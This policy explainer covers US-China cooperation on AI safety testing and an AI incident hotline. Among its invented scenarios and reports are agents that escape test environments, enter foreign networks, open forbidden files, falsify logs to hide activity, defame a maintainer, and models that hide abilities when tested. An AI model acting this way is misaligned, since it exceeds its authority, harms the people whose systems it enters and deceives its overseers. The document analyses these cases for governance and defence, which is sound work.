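To address loss of control, the contributors want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and hides its abilities or aims. They also want secure access for independent testers, and clear red lines for behaviour that undermines human control. Because developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, the contributors also ask for ways to check the supervising systems.

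A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents and compares the rules that apply in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Two of the principles are that an agent should have only the access its task requires and that people should be able to interrupt it. Some principles are already easy to apply, but researchers are still working out how to manage groups of agents. This gap is important because the agents in the July incident worked together.

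The Consensus doesn't assign or fund any of this research. It also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Better research would not create those incentives, but diplomats can still use the list as a neutral agenda. American and Chinese delegations could each choose an item from a text that their own countries' scientists helped write.

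### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues consider which items would be least dangerous to work on with a rival. They ask whether cooperation in an area would advance the most capable AI anywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm. A partner could do harm by hiding a flaw in shared software, for example. They then rate four areas:

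| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Creates a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Methods of verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

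Protocols are the safest thing to work on together because they mostly consist of what all the parties already know. They include safety frameworks for developers and common definitions of an AI incident. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has published voluntary safety commitments that leading Chinese developers signed. Officials could compare these with the Seoul commitments line by line without learning anything secret. The main danger is that a country will use the drafting to favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese companies have sometimes done this in international standards bodies, but they consider it the exception.

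Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Working on verification together carries little risk because the parties can decide in advance what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner could still learn too much about the other side's chips, or hide a flaw in the tools that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

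Evaluations are riskier because a good tester has to draw out everything a model can do, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve a product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" once raised their scores on many tasks. Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks may also contain secret information. Shared infrastructure, such as computers, is risky because a partner can use it for something else.

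These ratings don't rule out all work in an area. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing the systems that monitor and control AI models avoids some of the risks of testing the models, so work on loss of control could begin with monitoring. For example, two institutes could compare how quickly their monitoring software detects an agent opening files it isn't permitted to use, without discussing how the agent was trained.

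The ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, all of whom worked at Western institutions. A Chinese team might, for example, be more suspicious of shared standards. Bucknall and colleagues also did not assess how useful cooperation would be in each area. Protocols are safe to share precisely when they contain little that is new, so governments that choose only the safest work may learn very little from each other.

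### Comparing results without sharing the model

Suppose institutes in two rival states, A and B, each want to know how often a new model from their own country goes beyond its authorised task. Neither will show the other its model, and both keep their test tasks secret because a developer could train a model to pass them. They could proceed as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. **Agree on what counts.** Each task gives an agent a job, a list of files it may use, and a forbidden shortcut. For example, the agent has to repair a program, and a password in a folder that isn't on its list would make the repair easy. If the agent opens the folder, it has overstepped.
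2. **Practise on 20 sample tasks.** Both institutes score the same records of an agent's actions. They disagree on three, in which the agent listed the names of forbidden files but didn't open them, so they add a rule for this.
3. **Write 200 secret tasks each and seal them.** A computer turns each task, together with a random string of characters, into a short code called a hash. Nobody can work out the task from its code, but changing the task would change the code. The institutes exchange their 200 codes before testing, so neither can replace awkward tasks afterwards.
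4. **Test two models each.** Each institute runs its own country's new model on its own tasks. It also runs an open-weight model that both have downloaded, with the same tools, time limit and number of attempts.
5. **Exchange the totals.** Neither side hands over the detailed records.
6. **Check a sample.** Each institute picks ten of the other's codes at random. The owner reveals those tasks and their random strings, and the partner checks that they match the codes. It can also rerun the tasks on the open-weight model. Both institutes then retire the revealed tasks.

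| Model | Overstepped on A's tasks | Overstepped on B's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| A's new model | 10 of 200 (5%) | Not tested |
| B's new model | Not tested | 18 of 200 (9%) |

The institutes have no good evidence that either model is safer. B's model overstepped more often than A's, at 9% against 5%, but the open-weight model also overstepped more often on B's tasks, which suggests that B wrote more tempting ones. A's model overstepped 0.25 times as often as the open-weight model, and B's 0.30 times as often. With only 200 tasks on each side, chance could easily explain this difference. Without the open-weight model for comparison, the institutes might have spent the meeting arguing over the gap between 5% and 9%.

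The adjustment assumes that if one set of tasks makes the open-weight model misbehave more often than another set does, it raises the new models' rate of misbehaviour by the same proportion. Both new models might also have recognised the test and behaved better than they would in real use. Neither institute can tell whether the other reported its new model's score honestly, because neither sees the other's new model. The method is good for improving tests but not for checking compliance with an agreement.

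Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private. In a later round, a model might be tested on a rival's secret tasks inside such an environment, if both sides trusted it.

### A joint laboratory

Some advocates want rivals to share a laboratory, often modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Bucknall and colleagues discuss one version, a shared cluster of computers for safety research. Some of this research needs very large models, which require more computing power than most universities can afford. The partners could also use the cluster to test ways to verify what computers are doing. If one partner misused the cluster to build more powerful AI, the others would be more likely to notice than if it did so at home.

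The precedents are mixed. CERN has outlasted many political crises, but its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, which is easier in particle physics than in AI. The fusion project ITER brings together the United States, China and Russia, among others, but it is nine years behind schedule and private companies may overtake it. A similar delay would be worse in AI, because the laboratory might open with equipment suited to models no longer in use.

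If the laboratory built the most capable models, it would need its members' best chips and closely guarded methods, and whoever ran it would have the centralised control that LeCun fears. A laboratory that studied only open-weight models would avoid most of these problems and could still research how to monitor and stop agents. However, it could miss the most dangerous behaviour, which may appear first in models that companies haven't released.

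American export controls would complicate even the modest version. Because the November rules also cover rented chips, Chinese scientists might need special permission to use the cluster. Before building anything, the partners could rent less advanced computers in a third country such as Singapore for a year and use them to study a single model. If they couldn't agree on who may log in, they would learn that before spending much money.

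### Whether safety research helps a rival catch up

Critics object, with good examples, that safety research also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they rated highly. This makes the model both better behaved and more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use a test of cyberattack skills to train a model in those skills. Research into how models work internally has also inspired a few designs that are more efficient but no safer. These designs help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies under export controls.

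The best reply is that the risk depends on what the rival would gain from a particular exchange that it could not soon get elsewhere. American companies and universities already publish much of their research on how models work internally, so keeping published work out of official talks protects little. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are only three to 12 months behind the frontier. Some exchanges also reveal no technique. In the example above, knowing that A's model overstepped on ten tasks out of 200 doesn't enable B to build a better model.

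The Consensus goes further and describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It cites *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall and others, for this, and Bengio and Sören Mindermann contributed to both, so the two are not independent.

The reply is weakest for unpublished ways of drawing out a model's full abilities and for tests of weapons skills. A few months' advantage could matter in these areas, and governments have good reason to share such work only with close allies, if at all. Scientists who want to collaborate may not be the best judges of which exchanges are safe. Each institute could ask an official with no stake in the project to review it using the four questions from Bucknall and colleagues, and allow two weeks for objections.

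Governments that aren't ready to share anything can still prepare. A May 2026 RAND paper assumes that the United States benefits from keeping its options open for future engagement with China and proposes five lines of effort for doing so, according to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). An institute could, for example, separate the shareable parts of each new test from the sensitive ones while writing it.

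The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, wants the United States to act sooner. It suggests that the two governments announce a working group on how each side uses testing, along with a date for its first meeting. Setting a date would do little good if the American institute then needed six months to find out which tests it was allowed to show.

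## Building a channel for AI incidents

If an AI agent enters a country's networks, officials may have only hours to find out why, and the people who know are probably abroad. An incident channel gives those officials a standing line to the other country's government, with named contacts and agreed procedures. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create one, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work.

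### Accident or attack

Suppose technicians at a Chinese power company find an intruder in their network using stolen passwords and sending data to rented servers in Virginia. It could be an American intelligence operation or an AI agent that escaped from a company's test. If it is an intelligence operation, Chinese officials will want to hide what they know and perhaps prepare to retaliate. If it is an escaped agent, they should share what they know with Washington at once, because the company running the agent may be able to shut it down.

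According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if an incident like the OpenAI break-ins reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack.

A message can't prove that an intrusion was an accident. If an American official announces that the agent will stop at 3:10 and it does, the damage ends, but an intelligence agency could also stop a deliberate attack at an announced time. The United States would be more convincing if it handed over details that would ruin a deliberate operation, such as every machine the agent entered and the flaw it used to get in.

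The existing lines between the United States and China are poorly suited to AI incidents. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Karson and Koh find them lacking in speed, expertise, procedures and resilience. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, for example, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The person who answers may also not know what an escaped AI agent can do.

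### What the two governments left open

Each government's account of the September summit mentions the channel in one sentence. Neither account defines "incident", names the agencies that will run the channel, or specifies what information they will exchange. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times.

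Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's Commerce Ministry listed the incident channel among the results of September's trade talks. This suggests that the trade officials who lead the AI dialogue may also run the channel. If they do, the next trade dispute could disrupt it. The current trade truce expires in January.

The day after the summit, President Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was so far ahead, according to Associated Press' *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). He could hold this view and still support the channel, since a warning about a runaway agent needn't reveal how its developers built it. But a cautious official might take his remark as a reason not to send any warnings.

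Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said one of his aims was a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The summit produced no published details of the line, and by early December there was no public sign that it was working. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was still calling for crisis hotlines between the West and China, Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*.

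### What earlier channels did

The United States has decades of experience with such channels. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces US arrangements with Moscow, which have mostly worked better than those with Beijing.

| Channel | Agreed | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | 1963 | Messages between leaders | Modernised in 1971, 1984 and 1988 |
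| US-Soviet incidents at sea agreement | 1972 | Warnings and a yearly review between navies | Still in force; the navies missed three yearly reviews |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 1987 | Notices required by arms agreements | Gradually took on most such notices |
| US-Soviet launch notification agreement | 1988 | Notice of long-range missile tests | No reported disruptions |
| US-China hotline | 1998 | Calls between leaders | Unanswered in 1999 and 2001 |
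| US-China military maritime talks | 1998 | Safety of ships and aircraft | China cancelled them in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |
| US-Russian Joint Data Exchange Center | 2000 | Shared data on missile launches | Never opened |
| US-China Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Calls between defence officials | Dormant in crises in 2022 and 2023 |

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are offices in Washington and Moscow where translators and experts exchange official notices. The 1988 agreement gave them regular work by requiring each side to announce a test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The agreement has only six short articles. Alberque and colleagues report that both countries still comply, despite the war in Ukraine, though most information on compliance is confidential.

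The Joint Data Exchange Center was much more ambitious. In Moscow, 16 Americans and 19 Russians, with 62 Russian support staff, were to work side by side and share data from their countries' early-warning systems around the clock. The plan failed because of disagreements over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last and broad, intrusive ones tend to fail. That seems right, but a modest agreement also gives the parties less to quarrel about, so its survival doesn't show how much it reduced the danger.

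A notice can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

The main evidence against relying on a line to Beijing comes from Karson and Koh. They write that hotline calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. President Clinton did speak to President Jiang Zemin about a week after the bombing, but the silence covered the days when a call mattered most. China also left the Defense Telephone Link dormant, without formally suspending it, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and when a Chinese balloon crossed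 the United States in 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* also describes a hotline call that the Chinese military didn't connect, and raises the concern that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

The military maritime talks have a mixed record. They had been running for three years when the aircraft collided near Hainan, and China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest Pelosi's visit. But the two militaries resumed them in April 2024, which suggests that both still found them useful.

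China doesn't object to notification in principle. Alberque and colleagues note that it has refused a missile launch notification agreement with the United States, citing operational security and intelligence gathering, but has had one with Russia since 2009. In 2024 it gave the United States and other countries advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific. The obstacle seems to be distrust of Washington, which a narrow channel for AI incidents might get around.

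### Who takes part and who hosts

Karson and Koh want only the United States and China in the channel, because they lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. This leaves out other victims, such as Australia, but Metreweli's proposal would include at least some of them.

Negotiators can start with two states and make the arrangement easy for others to copy. France and Britain set up their own hotlines with Moscow within four years of the American one. Alberque and colleagues list 17 hotlines between pairs of governments or alliances, including eight with China. The US Navy publishes its instructions for the incidents at sea agreement so that other countries can follow the same rules without negotiating a treaty. Washington and Beijing could likewise publish their message format and procedures while keeping only the messages secret.

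The next choice is between a civilian and a military host. Karson and Koh prefer civilians, because political shocks are more likely to disrupt military institutions. They suggest the following arrangement as one possibility:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic lead | State Department, which already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center | Foreign Ministry |
| Technical partner | CAISI, the government's main contact with frontier developers | Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which oversees security assessments of models |

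A State Department official directs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the internet regulator could lead instead, which would put the channel closer to people who understand the models and to senior political leaders. The regulator was only a supporting agency in earlier AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

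The case for having civilians run the channel rests on how China has treated military contacts, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Alberque and colleagues think the incidents at sea agreement may have survived because two navies run it, at some distance from politics. A civilian line also won't be enough if the runaway system is military. China and the United States agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications as well, so the civilian and military lines could share a message format and pass on each other's warnings.

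### What each side promises

Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for sharing information, with no enforceable commitments, because a government can't promise to report every runaway agent. A company may not have noticed the escape or may not have told anyone. By contrast, a government can promise to announce its own missile tests because it decides when to launch them.

Governments might stop using a purely voluntary line when it is most needed. One solution is for each government to make binding promises to staff the desk, acknowledge every message and take part in tests, while still deciding for itself what to disclose. Each side could easily see whether the other had kept these promises.

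The promises should also avoid conditions that neither side can check. In 2015 Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. ChinaTalk calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A promise that a duty officer will answer messages within 15 minutes is much easier to check.

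If one government wants the channel much more than the other, the less interested one can demand concessions for joining. Karson and Koh expect this to be less of a problem when both sides feel about equally threatened, and they have seen signs of that since the release of Claude Mythos.

### The desk and the message

The channel needs someone on duty at all hours to read incoming messages. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, and realistically five. A desk with one technical officer and one translator always on duty would need about ten people. Ten salaries are cheap for a great power, but the work is dull, and a ministry looking for savings may cut the desk.

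The technical officer should be able to tell whether a warning makes sense and reach the developer's engineers within the hour, but doesn't have to understand every model. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI institutes. He said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that these systems are underdeveloped, but would start building the channel before they are ready, because waiting could take too long.

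Political turnover makes the channel harder to staff. Trump recently replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages, according to KJZZ. RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA* reports that America's cybersecurity agency has lost many staff and has had no Senate-confirmed head for nearly two years. The contact list should therefore name posts as well as people, and both sides should check it every month.

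A fixed message format saves time and prevents arguments about wording. Karson and Koh suggest building one from existing work, including the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. For the intrusion at the power company, the first American message might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message and time | Number 1, sent at 18:40 UTC; next update by 20:40 |
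| What happened | An AI agent left a company's test environment at about 14:30 UTC |
| Effects in your country | It entered at least two machines at a power company |
| How to recognise it | Four server addresses, attached |
| What we have done | The company has cancelled the agent's passwords; some copies may still be running |
| What we ask of you | Block the four addresses and keep your logs |
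| What we don't know | Whether the agent copied any files |

The message doesn't name the company, describe the model or blame anyone. It also has a field for what the sender doesn't know, so officials are less tempted to wait for a complete account before writing.

The receiver has to be sure that a message is real. Anyone with a good AI voice generator could phone a ministry and claim to be the American duty officer. Written messages with a digital signature are safer. The sender's computer uses a secret key to produce a code from the text, and the receiver uses a matching public key to check that the code was made with that secret key and that nobody has changed the text. Officials can exchange the public keys in person. They should also keep the equipment off ordinary government networks, which an AI agent may already have entered, and have a second route through the embassies.

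A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government could unknowingly pass on false records, so the desk should state which facts it has confirmed with a second source.

Both sides also need deadlines. They could start with 15 minutes for an acknowledgement and two hours for a first reply, then adjust those limits after a few tests. "We don't know yet" should count as a reply. Most messages can stay with the duty officers and their ministries, but some need to go higher. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

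### Keeping the line open

The operators of the original Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour, often passages of literature. This way, they found faults early and knew the machine worked. Karson and Koh also want regular exchanges outside emergencies. The two desks could send a short message every day and run an unannounced exercise every few months, sometimes at night or on a public holiday.

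Exchanging messages daily also has a political benefit. When a president calls during a crisis, either answering or ignoring the call is a political gesture. If two duty officers have exchanged a message every morning for three years, the message they exchange the day after a quarrel between their governments carries much less political meaning. Stopping the messages would be a political act, and someone would have to order it.

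The governments could also agree in writing that neither will suspend the channel to express displeasure. A determined leader would ignore this commitment, but an official who wanted to keep the channel open could cite it. Karson and Koh recommend formal recognition, provisions for renewal and steady funding for similar reasons.

Channels seem to last longest when each side needs the information for its own safety. In October 2015, the United States and Russia set up an arrangement to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Russia suspended it in June 2017, but the two sides were soon using it again, presumably because their pilots still shared the same airspace. Triolo expects an AI channel to be useful in tense periods too, but thinks how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government is unlikely to send more confidential warnings if one is leaked to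 the press.

### From a line to a standing dialogue

Karson and Koh divide their channel's uses into three tiers, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. For example, the two desks might exchange a lesson from a failed test in an ordinary week, send a notification when an AI agent crosses a border, and then coordinate technical steps to stop it. Karson and Koh say "notification" instead of "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a legal duty. They exclude attribution, intelligence and wider disputes over AI governance from the channel.

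IAPS later published a broader proposal. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for incident notification
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

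(Karson, of the earlier text, is Karson Elmgren, so the two proposals share an author.)

Karson and Koh proposed a line with a narrow purpose. Godek and Elmgren later proposed an institution that would create such a line and learn from its use. They model it on the military maritime talks, with a coordinating group and several subgroups. Their plan includes military and civilian subgroups and industry representatives, whereas Karson and Koh wanted civilian hosts and treated CAISI as the link to companies. For military AI in the physical world, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, including the telephone link that needs 48 hours' notice.

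The post-incident review is the most useful addition. If the power company's intruder turned out to be an American AI agent, engineers from both countries could meet a month later and work out why the warning took four hours. Industry representatives would help, since they may be the only people who know the reason. But a larger structure could give the two governments more to argue about, as the Joint Data Exchange Center did. Godek and Elmgren would introduce the structure in phases. The notification desk should probably come first, and it should be able to stay open if a subgroup stops meeting.

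### Objections to a channel

#### Nobody may answer

The calls of 1999 and 2001 make this a serious objection. Daily messages and civilian staff make a reply more likely, but they can't guarantee one. The two sides should at least agree in advance that silence is not an admission of guilt, and each should plan for an incident in which the other doesn't answer. A failed channel does little harm unless commanders have come to depend on it.

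#### A state may use it to deceive

A government could attack its rival and then report the attack as an accident. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had used an AI-assisted tool against American systems, according to RMF24. China's embassy replied that Beijing opposes hacking. Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile state operations to other mechanisms, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident is one.

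An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a message should change the victim's beliefs. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects the other government to send an accident notice in 90% of real accidents and, falsely, in 30% of attacks. Receiving a notice then raises the probability that the incident was an accident from 50% to 75%. If the notice has to contain details that would wreck a real operation, perhaps only 5% of attacks would be followed by one. Receiving a notice would then raise the probability to about 95%, provided honest governments remain as willing to send them.

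If no notice comes, the chance that the incident in the original case was an accident falls to about 13%. An honest government that hasn't yet heard from its own company will therefore look guilty. To reduce this danger, the victim should be able to ask about the incident through the channel before drawing a conclusion, and both governments need their companies to report incidents to them quickly.

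#### It may reveal weaknesses

A victim that asks for help shows its rival which of its systems are easy to break into. The country that sends a warning reveals that one of its developers lost control of an agent, and perhaps what the agent can do. The message can leave out much of this information. For example, the Chinese power company could confirm the four server addresses without describing its network.

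The objection is harder to answer when the agent has used a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Describing the flaw would help the victim close it, but would also let the rival's hackers use it in their own attacks. The sender could describe a temporary defence first and disclose the flaw once a repair exists. That may leave the victim exposed for several days, and a duty officer shouldn't make that decision alone.

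#### It may stand in for prevention

A channel doesn't stop any agent from escaping. Like the talks themselves, it could become a substitute for precautions at home.

However, a prevention treaty may not be a possible alternative. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. A working channel could also help a little with prevention, because each review would show which safeguard had failed.

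### Judging whether a channel works

Officials could go through this checklist twice a year, and journalists and legislators could ask some of the same questions. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the American-Chinese channel met any of these tests.

| Question | Evidence for a yes |
|---|---|
| Does each side know whom to contact? | A list of posts and names, checked within the past month |
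| Does someone answer at any hour? | An acknowledgement within 15 minutes in an unannounced test at night |
| Does that person understand the warning? | The officer explains a sample message correctly and reaches an engineer within an hour |
| Do companies tell their own government? | The desk heard of the last serious incident before the press did |
| Can the desks recognise a forgery? | They rejected a false message in an exercise |
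| Does the warning reach the people who must act? | The operator of the affected network received it within an agreed time |
| Do the desks use the line in quiet periods? | A log of routine messages with no long gaps |
| Does it survive a quarrel? | Both desks answered on the day of new sanctions or a military incident |
| Do other affected countries hear? | The two governments have agreed who will warn them, and have practised it |
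| Does anyone learn from incidents? | A joint review led a developer or ministry to change something |

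## Deciding which incidents to report and how to respond

A duty officer with a working line to the other country still has to decide which incidents to report. A notification threshold is the agreed test for whether a government must report an incident to another state, should consider reporting it, or does not need to.

### How to write a threshold

A usable threshold settles what kind of event counts, how sure the government has to be, when the clock starts, how long the government then has, and what it may leave out. An illustrative draft might read:

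> Each government will notify the other within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that an AI agent operated from its territory has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission. The notice need not name the company or describe the model.

Engineers can look for this event in their logs, and the phrase "good reason to believe" lets officials send a notice before they have proved the cause. A promise to report "serious AI incidents that threaten international security" would be much easier to negotiate, but a duty officer who had to decide quickly couldn't tell whether it applied.

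In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness in existing law. The EU's AI Act counts infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights" as one kind of serious incident. To apply this, a company would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and work out how an infringement would appear in its own data. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for such phrases before an incident, and testing them on real cases.

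### What nuclear, health and financial rules offer

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A government must report an accident if its radiological consequences could cross a border, even if they are mild at home. The seven-level scale that rates the severity of nuclear events came later and is meant to inform the public. Diplomats can likewise keep the duty to report an AI incident separate from the rating of its severity, because officials can often tell that an incident concerns another country well before they know how bad it is.

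Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, officials assess whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours, even if officials haven't confirmed the cause. Governments must always report four diseases, including smallpox.

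Under the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, a computer failure that affects a critical service can count as major if, for example, it affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours. Firms must also check every month for smaller failures from the past six months that had the same cause, and treat them as one major incident if together they meet the criteria.

Countries can detect radiation from an accident abroad even if no one reports it. In 1986, Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident. An intrusion by an AI agent may leave no sign that an AI was involved, so a threshold for reporting AI incidents depends much more on the honesty and attentiveness of the country the agent came from.

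### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues combined ideas from these fields with Californian and European AI rules. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which officials work through in order:

1. **Was AI a cause?** If this is unclear, officials keep the incident under review while they find out more.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The criteria exclude no domain, not even the military.
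3. **Does the incident meet an immediate trigger?** There are three: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model that nobody has confirmed is contained, and a developer that can't confirm it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down a system. Any one of them means escalation.
4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Officials add up the harm from incidents with a common root cause. They look back about 30 days for a technical cause such as a shared model, 60 for similar uses, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
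5. **How severe is the harm?** Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale means escalation.
6. **Is it spreading across borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action abroad.
7. **Is there permanent damage with consequences for other countries?** If so, officials escalate.
8. **Was it a near miss?** If the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries, officials send an alert.

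Escalation mobilises other states. An alert only informs them or offers help. Officials drop any incident that leads to neither.

The immediate triggers matter most for loss of control. Gomez and colleagues justify them by arguing that there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. A developer may know that its agent has escaped without knowing what the agent did to a hospital abroad. If a rule requires notice only once harm is confirmed, the harm may have spread by the time the notice arrives.

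Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The case closest to loss of control involved an AI coding agent that researched and publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so arguably no developer could confirm that it could stop the agent. That would require immediate escalation, but the incident received only an alert. The alert was sensible, since few governments would want to convene over the defamation of one person. The case suggests that this trigger for escalation needs a minimum level of capability or potential harm.

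The criteria are also unclear on military AI. The second criterion excludes nothing, yet a case about reported AI targeting in war was dropped from the test because it was military. Gomez and colleagues estimate that it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten, and say such cases might be referred elsewhere. Unless negotiators settle in the text whether military incidents are covered, each side will choose the reading that suits it.

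The trial was small, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently. It also took place before the incidents of summer 2026.

### False alarms and missed incidents

A reporting threshold can fail by flagging harmless events or missing serious ones. In a hypothetical year, officials consider 200 events, of which four are serious. A loose threshold catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A strict one catches 75% and wrongly flags 2%.

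| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events reported | 90% of 4 = 3.6 | 75% of 4 = 3 |
| Other events reported | 10% of 196 = 19.6 | 2% of 196 = 3.9 |
| Notices a year | About 23 | About 7 |
| Share of notices that are serious | About 16% | About 43% |
| Serious events missed | 0.4 a year | 1 a year |

Most notices are false alarms under either threshold because serious events are rare. This doesn't mean the officials are doing a bad job.

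Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds about 15.7 false alarms a year and catches 0.6 more serious events, or roughly 26 false alarms for each additional serious event. The loose threshold is better if missing a serious event does more than 26 times as much harm as a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm takes up five officials on each side for a day. Twenty-six of them would use 260 working days, which is a small burden compared with the harm from one runaway agent that a rival mistakes for an attack.

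However, this assumes that officials keep reading the notices carefully. If they act on every notice, they respond to three serious events a year under the strict threshold and 3.6 under the loose one. If the loose threshold leads them to overlook more than one serious warning in six, they respond to fewer serious events than they would under the strict one. False alarms may also do political harm, since a rival learns from every notice that a company has made a mistake.

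Governments can avoid much of this problem by using both thresholds. An event that meets the strict threshold would require an urgent notice, and one that meets only the loose threshold would require a routine notice the next working day. In the example, the desks would exchange about seven urgent notices a year and a routine one roughly every three weeks. Officials could review the routine notices each year and tighten the loose threshold if none had been useful.

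The figure of 200 events is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people in just ten evaluation runs.

### Why domestic reporting has to work first

Developers usually learn of an incident before their government does, so the government's ability to warn other states depends on what domestic law requires developers to report.

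| Rule | What developers report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | The state government |
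| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as a death | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches linked to a model | 5 days for such breaches | The EU's AI Office |

Sidhu and colleagues set out the deadlines in California and under the AI Act, and Gomez and colleagues give the Code's five-day limit. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the New York deadline when she signed the state's act in December 2025.

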